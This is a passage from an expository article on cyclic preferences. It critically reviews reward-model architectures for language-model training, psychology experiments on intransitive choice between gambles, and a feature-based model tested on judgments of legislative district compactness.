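where W is skew-symmetric. Huang and colleagues compare preferences to the board game *Stratego*, where higher ranks usually beat lower ones, but the marshal beats the miner, the miner defuses the mine and the mine destroys the marshal. In the hybrid model, a large enough reward lets D beat everything in a cycle. If the vectors have length 1 in a single plane and W is a quarter-turn, the last term lies between −1 and 1. Giving D a reward 2 higher than the others then guarantees that it wins at least 73% of the time.

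The hybrid's formula is the same as that of the product version of the blade-chest model, with r in place of γ and a neural network to compute the vectors. It is also a general preference model with two extra dimensions, one for the reward and one for a constant, so a slightly larger general preference model can represent everything the hybrid can. The hybrid's advantage may be that training finds a good ranking more easily.

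Huang and colleagues call the two parts "transitive" and "cyclic". Any table of log odds can be split this way by setting r(i) to item i's average log odds against the whole set, counting zero for itself. On a triad, the remainder for each pair is a third of the cycle sum. For the log odds of 2.4, 2.0 and 1.8, the scores of A, B and C are 0.20, −0.13 and −0.07, and the remainder is 2.07. The "cyclic" part contains everything that one score per item fails to fit, so it can be nonzero even without a preference cycle. The invented triad with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.7 has no cycle, but its remainder is 0.59.

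Even this split holds only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found that the vectors, each of length 1, averaged about (0.13, −0.51). They acknowledge that the vector part may therefore have learned some of the ordinary ranking.

### What the tests show

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their model can learn cycles by constructing some from UltraFeedback, a data set of AI ratings of responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three responses to one prompt that would form a cycle if the criterion changed between pairs. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. This produced four data sets of 216 to 363 instances.

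The general preference model predicted 100% of the choices correctly on all four. Bradley-Terry scored 50.0% on one and between 61.6% and 62.9% on the others. Any ranking must get at least one of the three choices in a three-way cycle wrong, so the best possible score for Bradley-Terry is 66.7% if each pair counts equally. Three of its four results are close to that, though Zhang and colleagues describe its performance as similar to random guessing.

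These results show that the general preference model can represent cycles, but not that people have cyclic preferences. The researchers created the cycles by switching criteria. Averaging each response's ratings over the four criteria would have produced a ranking from the same data, perhaps with ties. They also tested the models on the training data set, using different pairs, so the test doesn't show that the model would detect cycles in responses to new prompts.

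Huang and colleagues added a fourth response that beat the other three on every criterion. Accuracy rose from 50% to about 75% as the models learned to pick this dominant response, then rose further in those that learned the cycle. The hybrid learned to pick the dominant response faster than a four-dimensional general preference model and finished with higher accuracy. The two-dimensional general preference model failed to learn the cycle, as the theorem predicts.

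The models also differ on ordinary benchmarks. On RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, Zhang and colleagues' best general preference model scored 82.3% with the small Gemma 2B as its base, compared with 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. Huang and colleagues used RewardBench 2, a harder successor, and got smaller differences:

| Model | Dimensions | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
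|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1 | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General preference model | 2 | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General preference model | 4 | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid | 2 + 1 | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid | 4 + 1 | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The hybrid's best scores, reported without margins of error, are 1.23 and 0.85 percentage points above those of the closest competing models. Small design changes had effects of a similar size. With Llama, letting the vectors vary in length lowered the smaller hybrid's score by 0.97 points but raised the larger one's by 0.58.

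Huang and colleagues emphasise the "Ties" subset, which tests whether a model prefers several equally valid answers to incorrect ones. All scores on this subset are multiples of 1/102, which suggests it has 102 questions. If so, the hybrid answered one more question correctly than its closest rival with each base model.

Cycles are not needed to explain any of these benchmark gains. RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether a model can pick the best of four responses, and a model that gives each response a single score could do this perfectly by scoring the right one highest. It could also handle the ties by scoring all the valid answers equally. The vector models may have gained from their extra parameters, or from fitting training pairs whose preference probabilities are consistent with a ranking but not with the Bradley-Terry model. Real cycles in the training votes could also have helped, but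 benchmark accuracy cannot show that they did.

### The same form with named features

Feature-based models can have the same structure as the hybrid. In the linear context logit, the average features of a pair, x̄ = (xᵢ + xⱼ)/2, change the weights, so the log odds are (θ + Mx̄) · (xᵢ − xⱼ). We can write M as S + K, where S = (M + Mᵀ)/2 is symmetric and K = (M − Mᵀ)/2 is skew-symmetric.

As the previous section showed, the symmetric part only adds ½x·Sx to each item's score. For the skew-symmetric part, xᵢ·Kxᵢ and xⱼ·Kxⱼ are both zero, and the two mixed terms add up to xᵢ·Kxⱼ. The log odds are therefore

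u(xᵢ) − u(xⱼ) + xᵢ·Kxⱼ, where u(x) = θ·x + ½x·Sx.

This is a scalar reward plus a skew-symmetric term, as in the hybrid, but the vectors are lists of named features. The skew-symmetric term produces the restaurant cycle from the previous section, where a higher average price increased the weight on wine and reduced the weight on speed by the same amount. If p is a restaurant's price and g is its wine score minus its speed score, the term is ½(gᵢpⱼ − pᵢgⱼ), so the whole cycle lies in a plane with two interpretable axes, p and g.

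| Choice | Difference in u | Skew-symmetric term | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick Taco over Château Caviar | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Château Caviar over Steak Deluxe | −0.75 | 1.75 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Steak Deluxe over Quick Taco | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 62% |

The score u ranks Quick Taco first, Steak Deluxe second and Château Caviar last. But like the base weights, u depends on which price we set as zero, and using the expensive restaurants' price reverses the ranking. The hybrid has the same ambiguity when its vectors don't average to zero. We can't interpret its scalar reward as people's underlying preference without a rule for choosing the origin.

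We can check the named version because it predicts that changing the prices in a pair will change how much people care about wine. A general preference model fitted to the same restaurants could match every choice without making that prediction.

### Training without a single best response

When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response for the language model to learn. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats training as a game between two policies (a policy gives the probability of each response to a prompt). It aims for an equilibrium policy, which no other policy can beat more than half the time. Liu and colleagues favour this worst-case goal.

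In the cycle with log odds of 2.4, 2.0 and 1.8, the equilibrium is to give A 33% of the time, B 31% and C 36%. Zhang and colleagues' training method uses average log odds instead of win probabilities, which changes the shares to 32%, 29% and 39%.

Developers can approach the equilibrium through self-play. The language model produces several responses to each prompt, the preference model compares them, and training makes the winners more likely in the next round. When preferences form a cycle, training can keep shifting between responses without settling. If the language model mostly produces A, then C wins and becomes more common, which favours B, which then favours A. The proofs therefore guarantee that the average policy over many rounds approaches the equilibrium, but not that the latest policy does. Huang and colleagues train for three rounds and evaluate the latest policy.

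The results so far don't show that learned cycles improve the trained language model. After three rounds of training with a preference model based on Gemma 2B, Zhang and colleagues' method beat GPT-4 Turbo's responses 48.3% of the time on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with GPT-4 Turbo also acting as the judge. Using a Bradley-Terry reward instead gave 44.2%. But their method's responses were also 20% longer, and after a correction for length its win rate was 37.7%, compared with 42.2% for the Bradley-Terry reward.

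Results from Huang and colleagues' training schedule suggest more directly that the vector part contributed little. In round t, they multiply the scalar part of the hybrid by 1 + λ/√t and the vector part by 1 − λ/√t. With λ = 1, the vector part has no weight in the first round and only 42% of its normal weight in the third. This gave their best length-corrected win rate with Llama, 41.9%, compared with 40.6% when both parts had their normal weight throughout. With λ = −1, which emphasises the vector part, the rate was 38.7%. With λ = 2, the vector part's weight is negative in all three rounds, yet the rate was still 40.2%. This isn't a clean test, because the schedule also changes the weight on the scalar part.

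An equilibrium policy may also be the wrong target, depending on why people's preferences cycle. If the cycle in the example comes from top-1 selection and people's real standard is the full-feature utility, the equilibrium policy gives them an average utility of 3.1, while always giving them A would yield 3.4.

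## Whether individual people choose in cycles

Disagreement can make a group's choices cyclic even if no member's preferences are. But one person can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A at the same time, if the features they attend to change from pair to pair. Psychologists have looked for such people since the 1950s, mostly by asking participants to choose between the same gambles many times.

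### Tversky's gambles

Tversky designed five gambles that should produce cycles in anyone who follows a lexicographic semiorder, a rule under which people ignore small differences on the more important feature. Each gamble paid either one prize or nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
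| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the bigger prize when comparing neighbours, but the one with the better chance of winning when comparing gambles far apart in the list. These people would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

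Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took part in a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. They came back once a week for five weeks and judged each pair four times per session, so each made 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier choices harder to remember.

Six of the eight participants violated weak stochastic transitivity, and the violation was statistically significant for five of them by Tversky's test. All the violations were in the predicted direction. Participant 1 chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Another participant explained afterwards that he chose the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. He did not think this would make his choices intransitive.

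The cycles depended on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky gave 36 other students a single session with three sets of gambles. Thirteen met his screening criterion for cycles with the original set, six with a set that doubled the gaps between the chances of winning, and eight with a set that cut the steps between prizes from 25 cents to 10. He was testing whether reliable cycles were possible and did not claim that they were common.

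The top-t rule in the salient-feature model cannot explain these cycles if people describe the gambles only by prize and chance of winning, because the rule needs at least three features to produce a cycle. A different selection function could explain them, such as one that includes the chance of winning only when the two gambles' chances differ noticeably.

Tversky also tested choices between college applicants, whom he described by percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. He told 36 students that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. Fifteen passed a screening session, and Tversky built sets of five applicants around these students' apparent thresholds. The 15 students judged each pair three times, and their majority choices were cyclic in 31% of triads. Tversky calculated that noise around a ranking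 would make 20% of triads cyclic and that a lexicographic semiorder would make 30% cyclic. When one student saw his own cycles, he said he must have made a mistake somewhere.

### Could their rankings have changed?

Like Jim's adviser, Tversky's participants might have ranked their options differently at different times. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore tested whether some mixture of rankings could have produced their choices. With five gambles, this means checking 20 triangle inequalities together, two for each of the ten triads.

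Participant 1 broke six of the inequalities, but only slightly. This participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60% and e over a 85%, which adds up to 2.15. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.17, so the true sum could easily be 2 or less. Across all 20 inequalities, the p-value was 0.34.

Participant 3 chose a over d 60% of the time, d over e every time, and e over a 75% of the time, and these proportions sum to 2.35. Participant 3 was the only one of the eight with a clearly significant violation (p = 0.01), although participant 6 was borderline (p = 0.05). Because Tversky had selected these eight from 18 volunteers for their apparent cycles, Regenwetter and colleagues suggest that even the significant result might be due to chance.

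Tversky's own test also wrongly used a standard chi-square distribution for a hypothesis made up of inequalities. Iverson and Falmagne corrected the test in 1985 and found that only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 students, without screening anyone. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set used Tversky's gambles with prizes in 2007 dollars, another used cash gambles with equal expected values, and the third offered goods such as paperbacks, coffees and film rentals. One student significantly violated the triangle inequalities in both cash sets, and nobody did in the goods set. That makes two significant results in 54 tests, about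 what chance would produce at the 5% level.

Many of the students still gave cyclic answers. If we group each student's first answers to all the pairs, then their second answers, and so on, 11% of the triads for Tversky's gambles are cyclic, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. However, the student with the significant violations had fewer cyclic triads for these gambles than five students whose choices fitted a mixture of rankings perfectly. People who are nearly indifferent produce many cycles by accident, so a count of cycles is a poor measure of how cyclic their preferences are.

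Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled choices from different people. Only 12 fell outside the limits for a mixture of rankings, four of them significantly. Their test is reasonably sensitive to large violations. In simulations with 20 choices per pair, it rejected the mixture model 77% of the time when the true probabilities were random points outside the limits. But if a person's preferences are cyclic only some of the time, their choice probabilities may stay within the limits, and the test would then miss the cycles however many choices the person made.

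### Separating errors from preferences

Birnbaum (2021) argues in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* that people with transitive preferences can violate the triangle inequality, and people with intransitive preferences can satisfy it. Suppose someone always ranks gamble X above Y and Y above Z, but mistakenly picks the lower-ranked gamble in 10% of choices between X and Y, 10% between Y and Z, and 30% between X and Z. The choice probabilities are then the same as those of Bob's adviser and sum to 2.1, which violates the triangle inequality even though the person's ranking never changes.

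Suppose that someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X a third of the time, has the reverse cycle another third, and ranks the gambles X first, Y second and Z third the rest of the time. They choose X over Y two thirds of the time, Y over Z two thirds of the time, and Z over X one third of the time. These three proportions sum to 1.67, and the majority choices form a ranking, although the person's preferences are cyclic two thirds of the time.

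Birnbaum's true-and-error model separates errors from preferences by comparing a person's two answers to each question in a short session. It assumes that the person's preferences stay the same within the session, so any change of answer comes from an error. If the error rate for a pair is e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). An 18% rate of changed answers implies an error rate of 10%.

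Repetition also helps identify real cycles. The person with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30% gives the cyclic answers "X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X" 24% of the time, but gives them twice in only 6% of sessions. A person who really has these cyclic preferences and has a 10% error rate on every pair gives the cyclic answers twice in 53% of sessions.

A triad has three questions, so asking each one twice gives 64 possible sets of answers. The model uses three error rates and the probabilities of eight preference patterns, two of them cyclic, to explain how often each set occurs. To test transitivity, Birnbaum sets the probabilities of the two cyclic patterns to zero and checks whether the model fits significantly worse.

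He applied this method to 22 students who completed 30 short online sessions within two hours, after excluding two who seemed to answer at random. They saw four triads of gambles and judged each pair 60 times in total. In one triad, the prizes depended on the colour of a marble:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

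X pays more than Y on two colours, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Anyone who always chooses the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle.

For 20 of the 22 students, the most common preference pattern was a ranking. Thirteen usually preferred the gamble with the smaller spread of prizes, ranking them Y, X, Z. But seven students had significant cyclic patterns at least some of the time in at least one triad. Birnbaum estimated that 14% of preference patterns across all students and triads were cyclic, with 9% in the direction just described and 5% in the other.

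One student followed the first cycle about 95% of the time. Another mostly gave transitive answers at first, but gave the same cyclic answers in all four triads throughout the last eight sessions. This student's three choice probabilities add up to between 1.52 and 1.78 in every triad, which satisfies the triangle inequality, so testing that inequality doesn't detect any of the cycles.

Pooling the data would also hide these cycles. The first cycle contributes 3 to the triangle sum, the reverse cycle contributes 0, and a ranking contributes at most 2. If 9% of patterns follow the first cycle, 5% follow the reverse and 86% follow a ranking, the sum of the true preferences cannot exceed 0.27 + 1.72 = 1.99. A pooled data set can therefore satisfy the triangle inequality even when a noticeable minority of people have cyclic preferences, so the 107 pooled data sets provide little evidence against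 such a minority.

Birnbaum also found that repeated choices are not independent, although Regenwetter and colleagues' test assumes they are. When a pair appeared twice in one session, the students changed their answer 13.5% of the time, compared with 18.1% between sessions. For 15 of the 22 students, choices were significantly more similar when the sessions were closer together. This suggests that their preferences drifted gradually. A slowly changing ranking still obeys the triangle inequality on average, but the significance tests become unreliable because 20 related choices contain less information than 20 independent ones.

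The true-and-error model failed to fit three of the 22 students, including the one who switched to cyclic answers. That student's raw answers are still cyclic enough to make the conclusion fairly safe. The repetitive task may also have encouraged students to use artificial rules. Birnbaum included questions in which one gamble paid at least as much as the other on every colour, and more on some. Five students chose the worse gamble in these questions more than half the time, apparently because its prizes were less spread out. Birnbaum acknowledges that the design might also have created some of the cyclic preferences.

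### Cycles in fast choices

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses response times to distinguish cyclic preferences from cycles caused by mistakes. People tend to decide faster and make fewer mistakes when they have a strong preference. So if a cycle came from mistakes, at least one of its choices should tend to be slow.

Under their method, a person counts as preferring x to y if, for every time limit, the person chooses x at least as often as y among the choices made within that limit. A very long limit includes every choice, so the person must choose x at least half the time overall. Every cycle the method identifies therefore violates weak stochastic transitivity, but many violations don't pass this stricter test.

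Two participants from an earlier brain-scanning experiment illustrate the difference. Participant 26 chose a 29% chance of $500 over a 32% chance of $475 in 55% of trials, the $475 gamble over a 35% chance of $450 in 80%, and the $450 gamble over the $500 one in 60%. The last preference failed the response-time test, so the apparent cycle is inconclusive. Participant 27 chose a 41% chance of $400 over a 38% chance of $425 in 65% of trials, the $425 gamble over the 35% chance of $450 in 90%, and the $450 gamble over the $400 one in 60%. All three preferences passed, so Alós-Ferrer and colleagues classify this cycle as genuine.

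They applied the method to two experiments in which people chose repeatedly between gambles with one prize:

| | Davis-Stober and colleagues' data | Kalenscher and colleagues' data |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 60 | 30 |
| Repetitions of each pair | 48, in four conditions | 20 |
| Loops in which the method could determine every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those loops that were cyclic, for the median person | 19.7% | 9.1% |

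A loop here is a chain of three or more gambles that returns to its starting point, whether or not the preferences around it are cyclic. In the 2023 version of *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, the overall shares of cyclic loops were 19% and 14%. These are percentages of the loops that the method could classify, so they don't show what share of people have cyclic preferences.

The typical cycle was a series of small trade-offs that people would not accept as one large one. They repeatedly gave up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much lower chance of winning to get the original large prize back. Tversky's participants had made the opposite trades, repeatedly taking a bigger prize at slightly worse odds, then switching back to the best odds. A lexicographic semiorder can produce either cycle, depending on whether people care more about the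 prize or the chance of winning.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain the cycles they identify, even if the preferences change over time. Their conclusion depends on response times reflecting the size of the utility gap on every occasion. Jim's adviser, for example, makes her usual choice between any two meeting places on the two days when they are next to each other in her ranking, and the opposite choice on the day when they are at opposite ends. If larger gaps lead to faster decisions, her less common choices are the faster ones, and the method correctly finds no cycle. But if she decides equally quickly every day, she makes her usual choice twice as often within any time limit, and the method reports a cycle even though she has a ranking every day.

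The small number of repetitions also makes it hard to tell a preference from chance. Participant 27 chose the $450 gamble over the $400 one 12 times out of 20, but someone with no preference would have a one-in-four chance of choosing it at least 12 times. Response times add some information, but the mathematical guarantee applies to a person's true distribution of response times, which is hard to estimate from 8 choices of one gamble and 12 of the other.

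### Cycles predicted in advance

A cycle is better evidence for a theory if the theory predicted its direction. Many experimenters have therefore counted how often people follow the predicted cycle and how often they follow the reverse, and treated a large difference as evidence of cyclic preferences. But errors can produce the same difference. Suppose someone ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and makes a mistake 10% of the time on every pair. One mistake, choosing Z over X, produces the cycle "X over Y, Y over Z, Z over X", while the reverse cycle takes two mistakes. The first cycle therefore occurs in 8.1% of rounds and the reverse in 0.9%.

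This problem affects much of the evidence for regret theory. In 1991, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden reported cycles that seemed to support the theory, but *Risky decision making* (2016) notes that transitive models could also explain their data. Birnbaum describes a later test by Day and Loomes with three gambles: a 40% chance of 40, a 60% chance of 25 and an 80% chance of 15. The cycle that regret theory predicts was more common than its reverse. When Day and Loomes divided every chance of winning by four, the reverse cycle became more common, which the original theory does not allow. They could not tell whether a revised regret theory or a ranking with errors explained the results.

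Birnbaum and Schmidt (2009), in *Testing transitivity in choice under risk*, tested two models of risky choice that predict cycles. They asked each question more than once to estimate how often people chose in error. Few people repeated the cyclic patterns, and the data were consistent with everyone having transitive preferences.

Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, had more success producing cycles. They designed triads in which each gamble is more likely than not to pay more than the next, and report that a cycle can be the most common preference pattern. Birnbaum later took his four triads from this experiment. He also reanalysed the original choices, which 100 people had each made twice, and estimated that 11% of preference patterns followed the cycle predicted by the theory behind the design, while 18% followed the reverse cycle. The cyclic patterns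 were statistically significant in four of the 11 triads.

Birnbaum shows that, with suitable settings, Tversky's additive-difference model predicts the expected cycle if people shrink large gaps between prizes and the reverse cycle if they exaggerate them. But the version he tested cannot produce the ranking Y, X, Z in two of his four triads, and ten of his 22 students systematically followed that ranking in at least one of those two. A transitive theory in which people value each gamble separately and dislike a wide spread of prizes correctly predicted the most common pattern.

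The same gambles allow a rough test of salience theory. We can multiply each gap in the marble example by its salience, using the formula from the wheel gambles with θ close to zero:

| Choice | Gaps on red, white and blue | Sum of gaps times salience | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 5, 5, −7 | −1.8 | Y over X |
| Y over Z | −17, 5, 5 | −4.5 | Z over Y |
| Z over X | 12, −10, 2 | −1.1 | X over Z |

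This version of salience theory predicts that everyone will choose in the cycle "Y over X, Z over Y, X over Z". Birnbaum estimates that only 2% of his students' preference patterns in this triad followed that cycle. Butler and Pogrebna used the same prizes, but the gambles in a pair paid out independently instead of depending on the same marble. The theory then predicts the ranking Z, Y, X, yet Birnbaum estimates that 51% of the preference patterns followed the cycle. The simplest version of the theory therefore fails in both experiments, though other salience functions or a curved utility for money could change its predictions.

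Lexicographic semiorders also have a mixed record. In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard, Montgomery and Konstantinidis examined seven studies with Tversky's design and 129 participants. They used a simplified additive-difference model, in which people compare prizes with prizes and chances with chances. According to Birnbaum's summary, the model fitted about 85% of the participants acceptably, and about 30% seemed to violate weak stochastic transitivity in a way the model allows. As with Jim's adviser, some of these violations could come from changing rankings.

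Birnbaum also reviews two studies, with 136 and 1,405 participants, in which very few people showed systematic cycles. The studies also tested another prediction of lexicographic semiorders, that a feature with the same value in both options cannot affect the choice. For example, suppose one gamble pays $95 if you win and $5 if you lose, and another pays $55 if you win and $20 if you lose. If both have the same chance of winning, a lexicographic semiorder predicts the same choice whether that chance is 95% or 10%. Many people instead choose the first gamble when they will probably win and the second when they will probably lose. Even the few participants with cyclic preferences strongly violated the prediction, so lexicographic semiorders cannot explain their choices in general.

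The clearest evidence that individuals choose in cycles comes from Müller-Trede, Sher and McKenzie, who described options with unfamiliar features or left out some information. They expected this to make people's judgment of each option depend on the option it was paired with. In their first experiment, five of 22 participants significantly violated the triangle inequality. Birnbaum reports that Müller-Trede reanalysed the data with the true-and-error model, which makes different assumptions about errors, and found significant evidence of the predicted cycle in the same five people.

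A likely explanation is that people need context to judge an unfamiliar feature. A buyer who doesn't know which product scores are good might decide that 60 is poor after seeing 80, but good after seeing 40. The buyer can then choose in a cycle, because the value they give a score changes with the alternative.

### From gambles to text

None of these experiments used judgments of text, and several properties of the gambles made cycles unusually likely. Tversky arranged his gambles so that every gain in one feature came with a loss in the other, with steps small enough to ignore. Changing the size of the steps roughly halved the number of people who met his criterion. Different responses to the same prompt rarely form such a series. One response may be both more accurate and clearer than another, so ignoring either feature doesn't change the choice.

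How often people choose in cycles also depends on the type of option. In Regenwetter and colleagues' experiment, 11% of triads were cyclic for Tversky's gambles but only 3% for the gambles with goods as prizes. People probably had stronger preferences between books and coffees than between similar amounts of money. By the same reasoning, cycles should be more common when responses are close in quality than when one is plainly better.

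Gambles also make it easy to compare one feature at a time, because the prizes and chances appear separately. A person reading two essays sees one complete option and then the other. Tversky expected this kind of presentation to encourage people to give each option its own overall score. Judging the college applicants is closer to judging text in one way, because the students had to combine several traits into a judgment of general quality. But the students saw each trait as a separate score, whereas a reader has to notice an essay's qualities in the text.

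Müller-Trede and colleagues' results may be more relevant to text, because people often have to judge answers on subjects they don't know well, with no way to check the facts. An explanation might seem complete until the reader sees another that mentions an important exception. The second answer changes how the reader judges the first, and a different second answer might change it in another way. Five people out of 22 is enough to show that such cycles can occur, but not to reliably estimate how often they occur when people compare text.

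## How feature-based models perform on real comparison data

Bower and Balzano's salient-feature model compares two items only on the features that differ most between them. They tested it mainly on people's judgments of the shapes of legislative districts. Most people have never had to judge these shapes, so what they notice about one district may depend on the district beside it. The model recovered people's rankings better than a model that uses every feature. It is much less clear that it did better by explaining inconsistent choices, because the data contain few inconsistencies and no cycle of three districts.

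### Judging the shape of a district

Many US states require legislative districts to be compact, to guard against boundaries drawn for political advantage, but few define compactness. Scholars have proposed almost 100 measures of it, which often disagree. Kaufman, King and Komisarchik (2021), in *How to Measure Legislative District Compactness*, hypothesised that people nevertheless share one understanding of it.

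Kaufman and colleagues showed 40 online workers 20 pairs of districts and asked which district in each pair was more compact. On average, two workers agreed on 54% of the pairs, while random answers would agree on 50%. Two weeks later, the workers repeated only 65% of their own answers. The researchers then asked other people to rank 100 districts by compactness, including the 40 from the pairs. On the same 20 pairs, two people's rankings agreed 75% of the time, and one person's rankings from two weeks apart agreed 88%.

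Kaufman and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. People are good at seeing patterns in a whole set, and they find ranking more engaging than comparing a long series of pairs. When pairs are shown separately, people may also use a different dimension each time, judging one pair by roundness and the next by length. Bower and Balzano built their model on this last idea.

However, judging different pairs by different features doesn't explain the low reliability unless people also change features when they see the same pair again. If everyone always judged one pair by roundness and another by length, they would give the same answers two weeks later. The salient-feature model fixes the features for each pair, so answers are unreliable only when the two districts score almost equally on those features.

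The salient-feature model also assumes that everyone has the same choice probabilities. If so, one person's two answers to the same pair should agree no more often than answers from two people, unless the person remembers the first answer. In the data, answers from the same person agreed 65% of the time, compared with 54% for answers from different people, and only one worker mentioned that some of the districts might be repeats. This suggests that people differed in how they judged the pairs, which the model leaves out.

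Effort could also explain some of the unreliability. People spent 45 to 90 minutes ranking 100 districts, while the workers who judged pairs answered 20 quick questions that Kaufman and colleagues call tedious. In a later test where people ranked 20 districts, those who spent the longest agreed best with the predictions of a statistical model of compactness.

### Recovering the rankings

Bower and Balzano obtained two of Kaufman and colleagues' sets of pairwise choices. In one, 298 people judged 12 pairs each, and in the other, 90 people judged 20 pairs each. Dropping pairs with fewer than five votes left 5,150 comparisons of 94 pairs, covering 122 districts. Because 94 pairs are too few to link 122 districts, the districts form at least 28 groups with no comparisons between them. Plain Bradley-Terry therefore could not rank the whole set, but a model with features can, and Bower and Balzano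 had 27 features for each district.

They trained four models on the pairs and compared the models' rankings with rankings people had made directly. Besides the salient-feature and all-feature models, they used Ranking SVM, which also learns one weighted score but with a different loss, and RankNet, which uses a neural network to compute one score from the features. The table shows the average Kendall correlation between each model's ranking and each person's. This correlation is the share of pairs the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

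| Test rankings | People | Salient-feature | All-feature | Ranking SVM | RankNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny1 | 298 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Shiny2 | 103 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| UG1-j1 | 4 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| UG1-j2 | 4 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| UG1-j3 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| UG1-j4 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| UG1-j5 | 4 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

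The salient-feature model performed best on six of the seven test sets. Its simple average across the sets is 0.35, compared with 0.28 for RankNet and 0.21 for both the all-feature model and Ranking SVM. It ordered about 68% of pairs the same way the person did, compared with 60% for the all-feature model.

The seven results are not fully independent. The same four students produced all five UG1 sets, and one of those sets covers the same districts as Shiny1 and Shiny2. In the Shiny sets, at most ten districts had feature data, giving at most 45 pairs. Reversing one pair changes a person's correlation by 0.044, so the model's lead of 0.05 on Shiny1 could come from one or two pairs. The leads on UG1-j1 and UG1-j5 are much larger, but both come from the same four students.

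A model can improve on the all-feature model without using salience. RankNet closes about half the gap, even though it gives each district a single score and so cannot represent any change in which features matter from pair to pair.

The all-feature model was also handicapped by a very strong penalty on large weights. Bower and Balzano chose each model's settings by how well it matched the rankings of 13 other people, and the penalty chosen this way made the all-feature model's weights so small that a typical pair gets a predicted probability between 47% and 53%. Small weights alone wouldn't change the ranking, but such a strong penalty makes each weight depend almost entirely on how that feature alone is related to winning, even when several features measure nearly the same thing. This is a crude way to set weights, but the model apparently did worse with a weaker penalty.

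The salient-feature model performed best when it compared each pair on only the two features that differed most. People may really compare items this way, or using only two of the 27 features per comparison could make it easier to learn 27 weights from 94 pairs, regardless of what people attend to. Bower and Balzano could have distinguished between these explanations by selecting two features at random for each pair, or by giving the all-feature model a short list of features, but they report neither test.

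The salient-feature model also describes the choices themselves only roughly. It predicts the majority's choice in 69% of the pairs used to train it, compared with 56% for the all-feature model and 59% for RankNet.

### How much inconsistency there was to explain

Bower and Balzano suggest that their model did well because the data contain "significant violations of rational choice". Among the training pairs, they found 48 triads in which A beat B, B beat C and people had also compared A with C. Strong stochastic transitivity fails in 17 of these triads and moderate stochastic transitivity in three. Weak stochastic transitivity never fails, so none of the triads is a preference cycle. (A longer cycle is possible, because people did not compare every pair, but Bower and Balzano do not report one.)

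The 94 pairs average 55 votes each. With 55 votes, an estimate of a true probability of 60% has a standard error of 6.6 percentage points, which is enough to produce many apparent violations. The table gives rough estimates for three triads that fit Bradley-Terry exactly, so any violation observed in them is due to sampling error.

| True P(A over B), P(B over C), P(A over C) | Strong fails | Moderate fails | Weak fails |
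|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.69 | 30% | 5% | under 1% |
| 0.80, 0.55, 0.83 | 37% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.84 | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| District data (17, 3 and 0 of 48 triads) | 35% | 6% | 0% |

If all 48 triads were like the one in the first row, we would expect about 15 strong violations, two or three moderate ones and no cycles. Bower and Balzano found almost the same counts. The counts alone therefore don't refute the idea that each district has one score, but the calculation doesn't show that it is correct either, because the true probabilities are unknown and noise produces far fewer violations when the districts are further apart.

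The uncertainty is probably greater than the table implies, because some pairs may have had as few as five votes. The triads also share pairs (48 triads have 144 sides, but there are only 94 pairs), so a misleading result for one pair can produce several violations.

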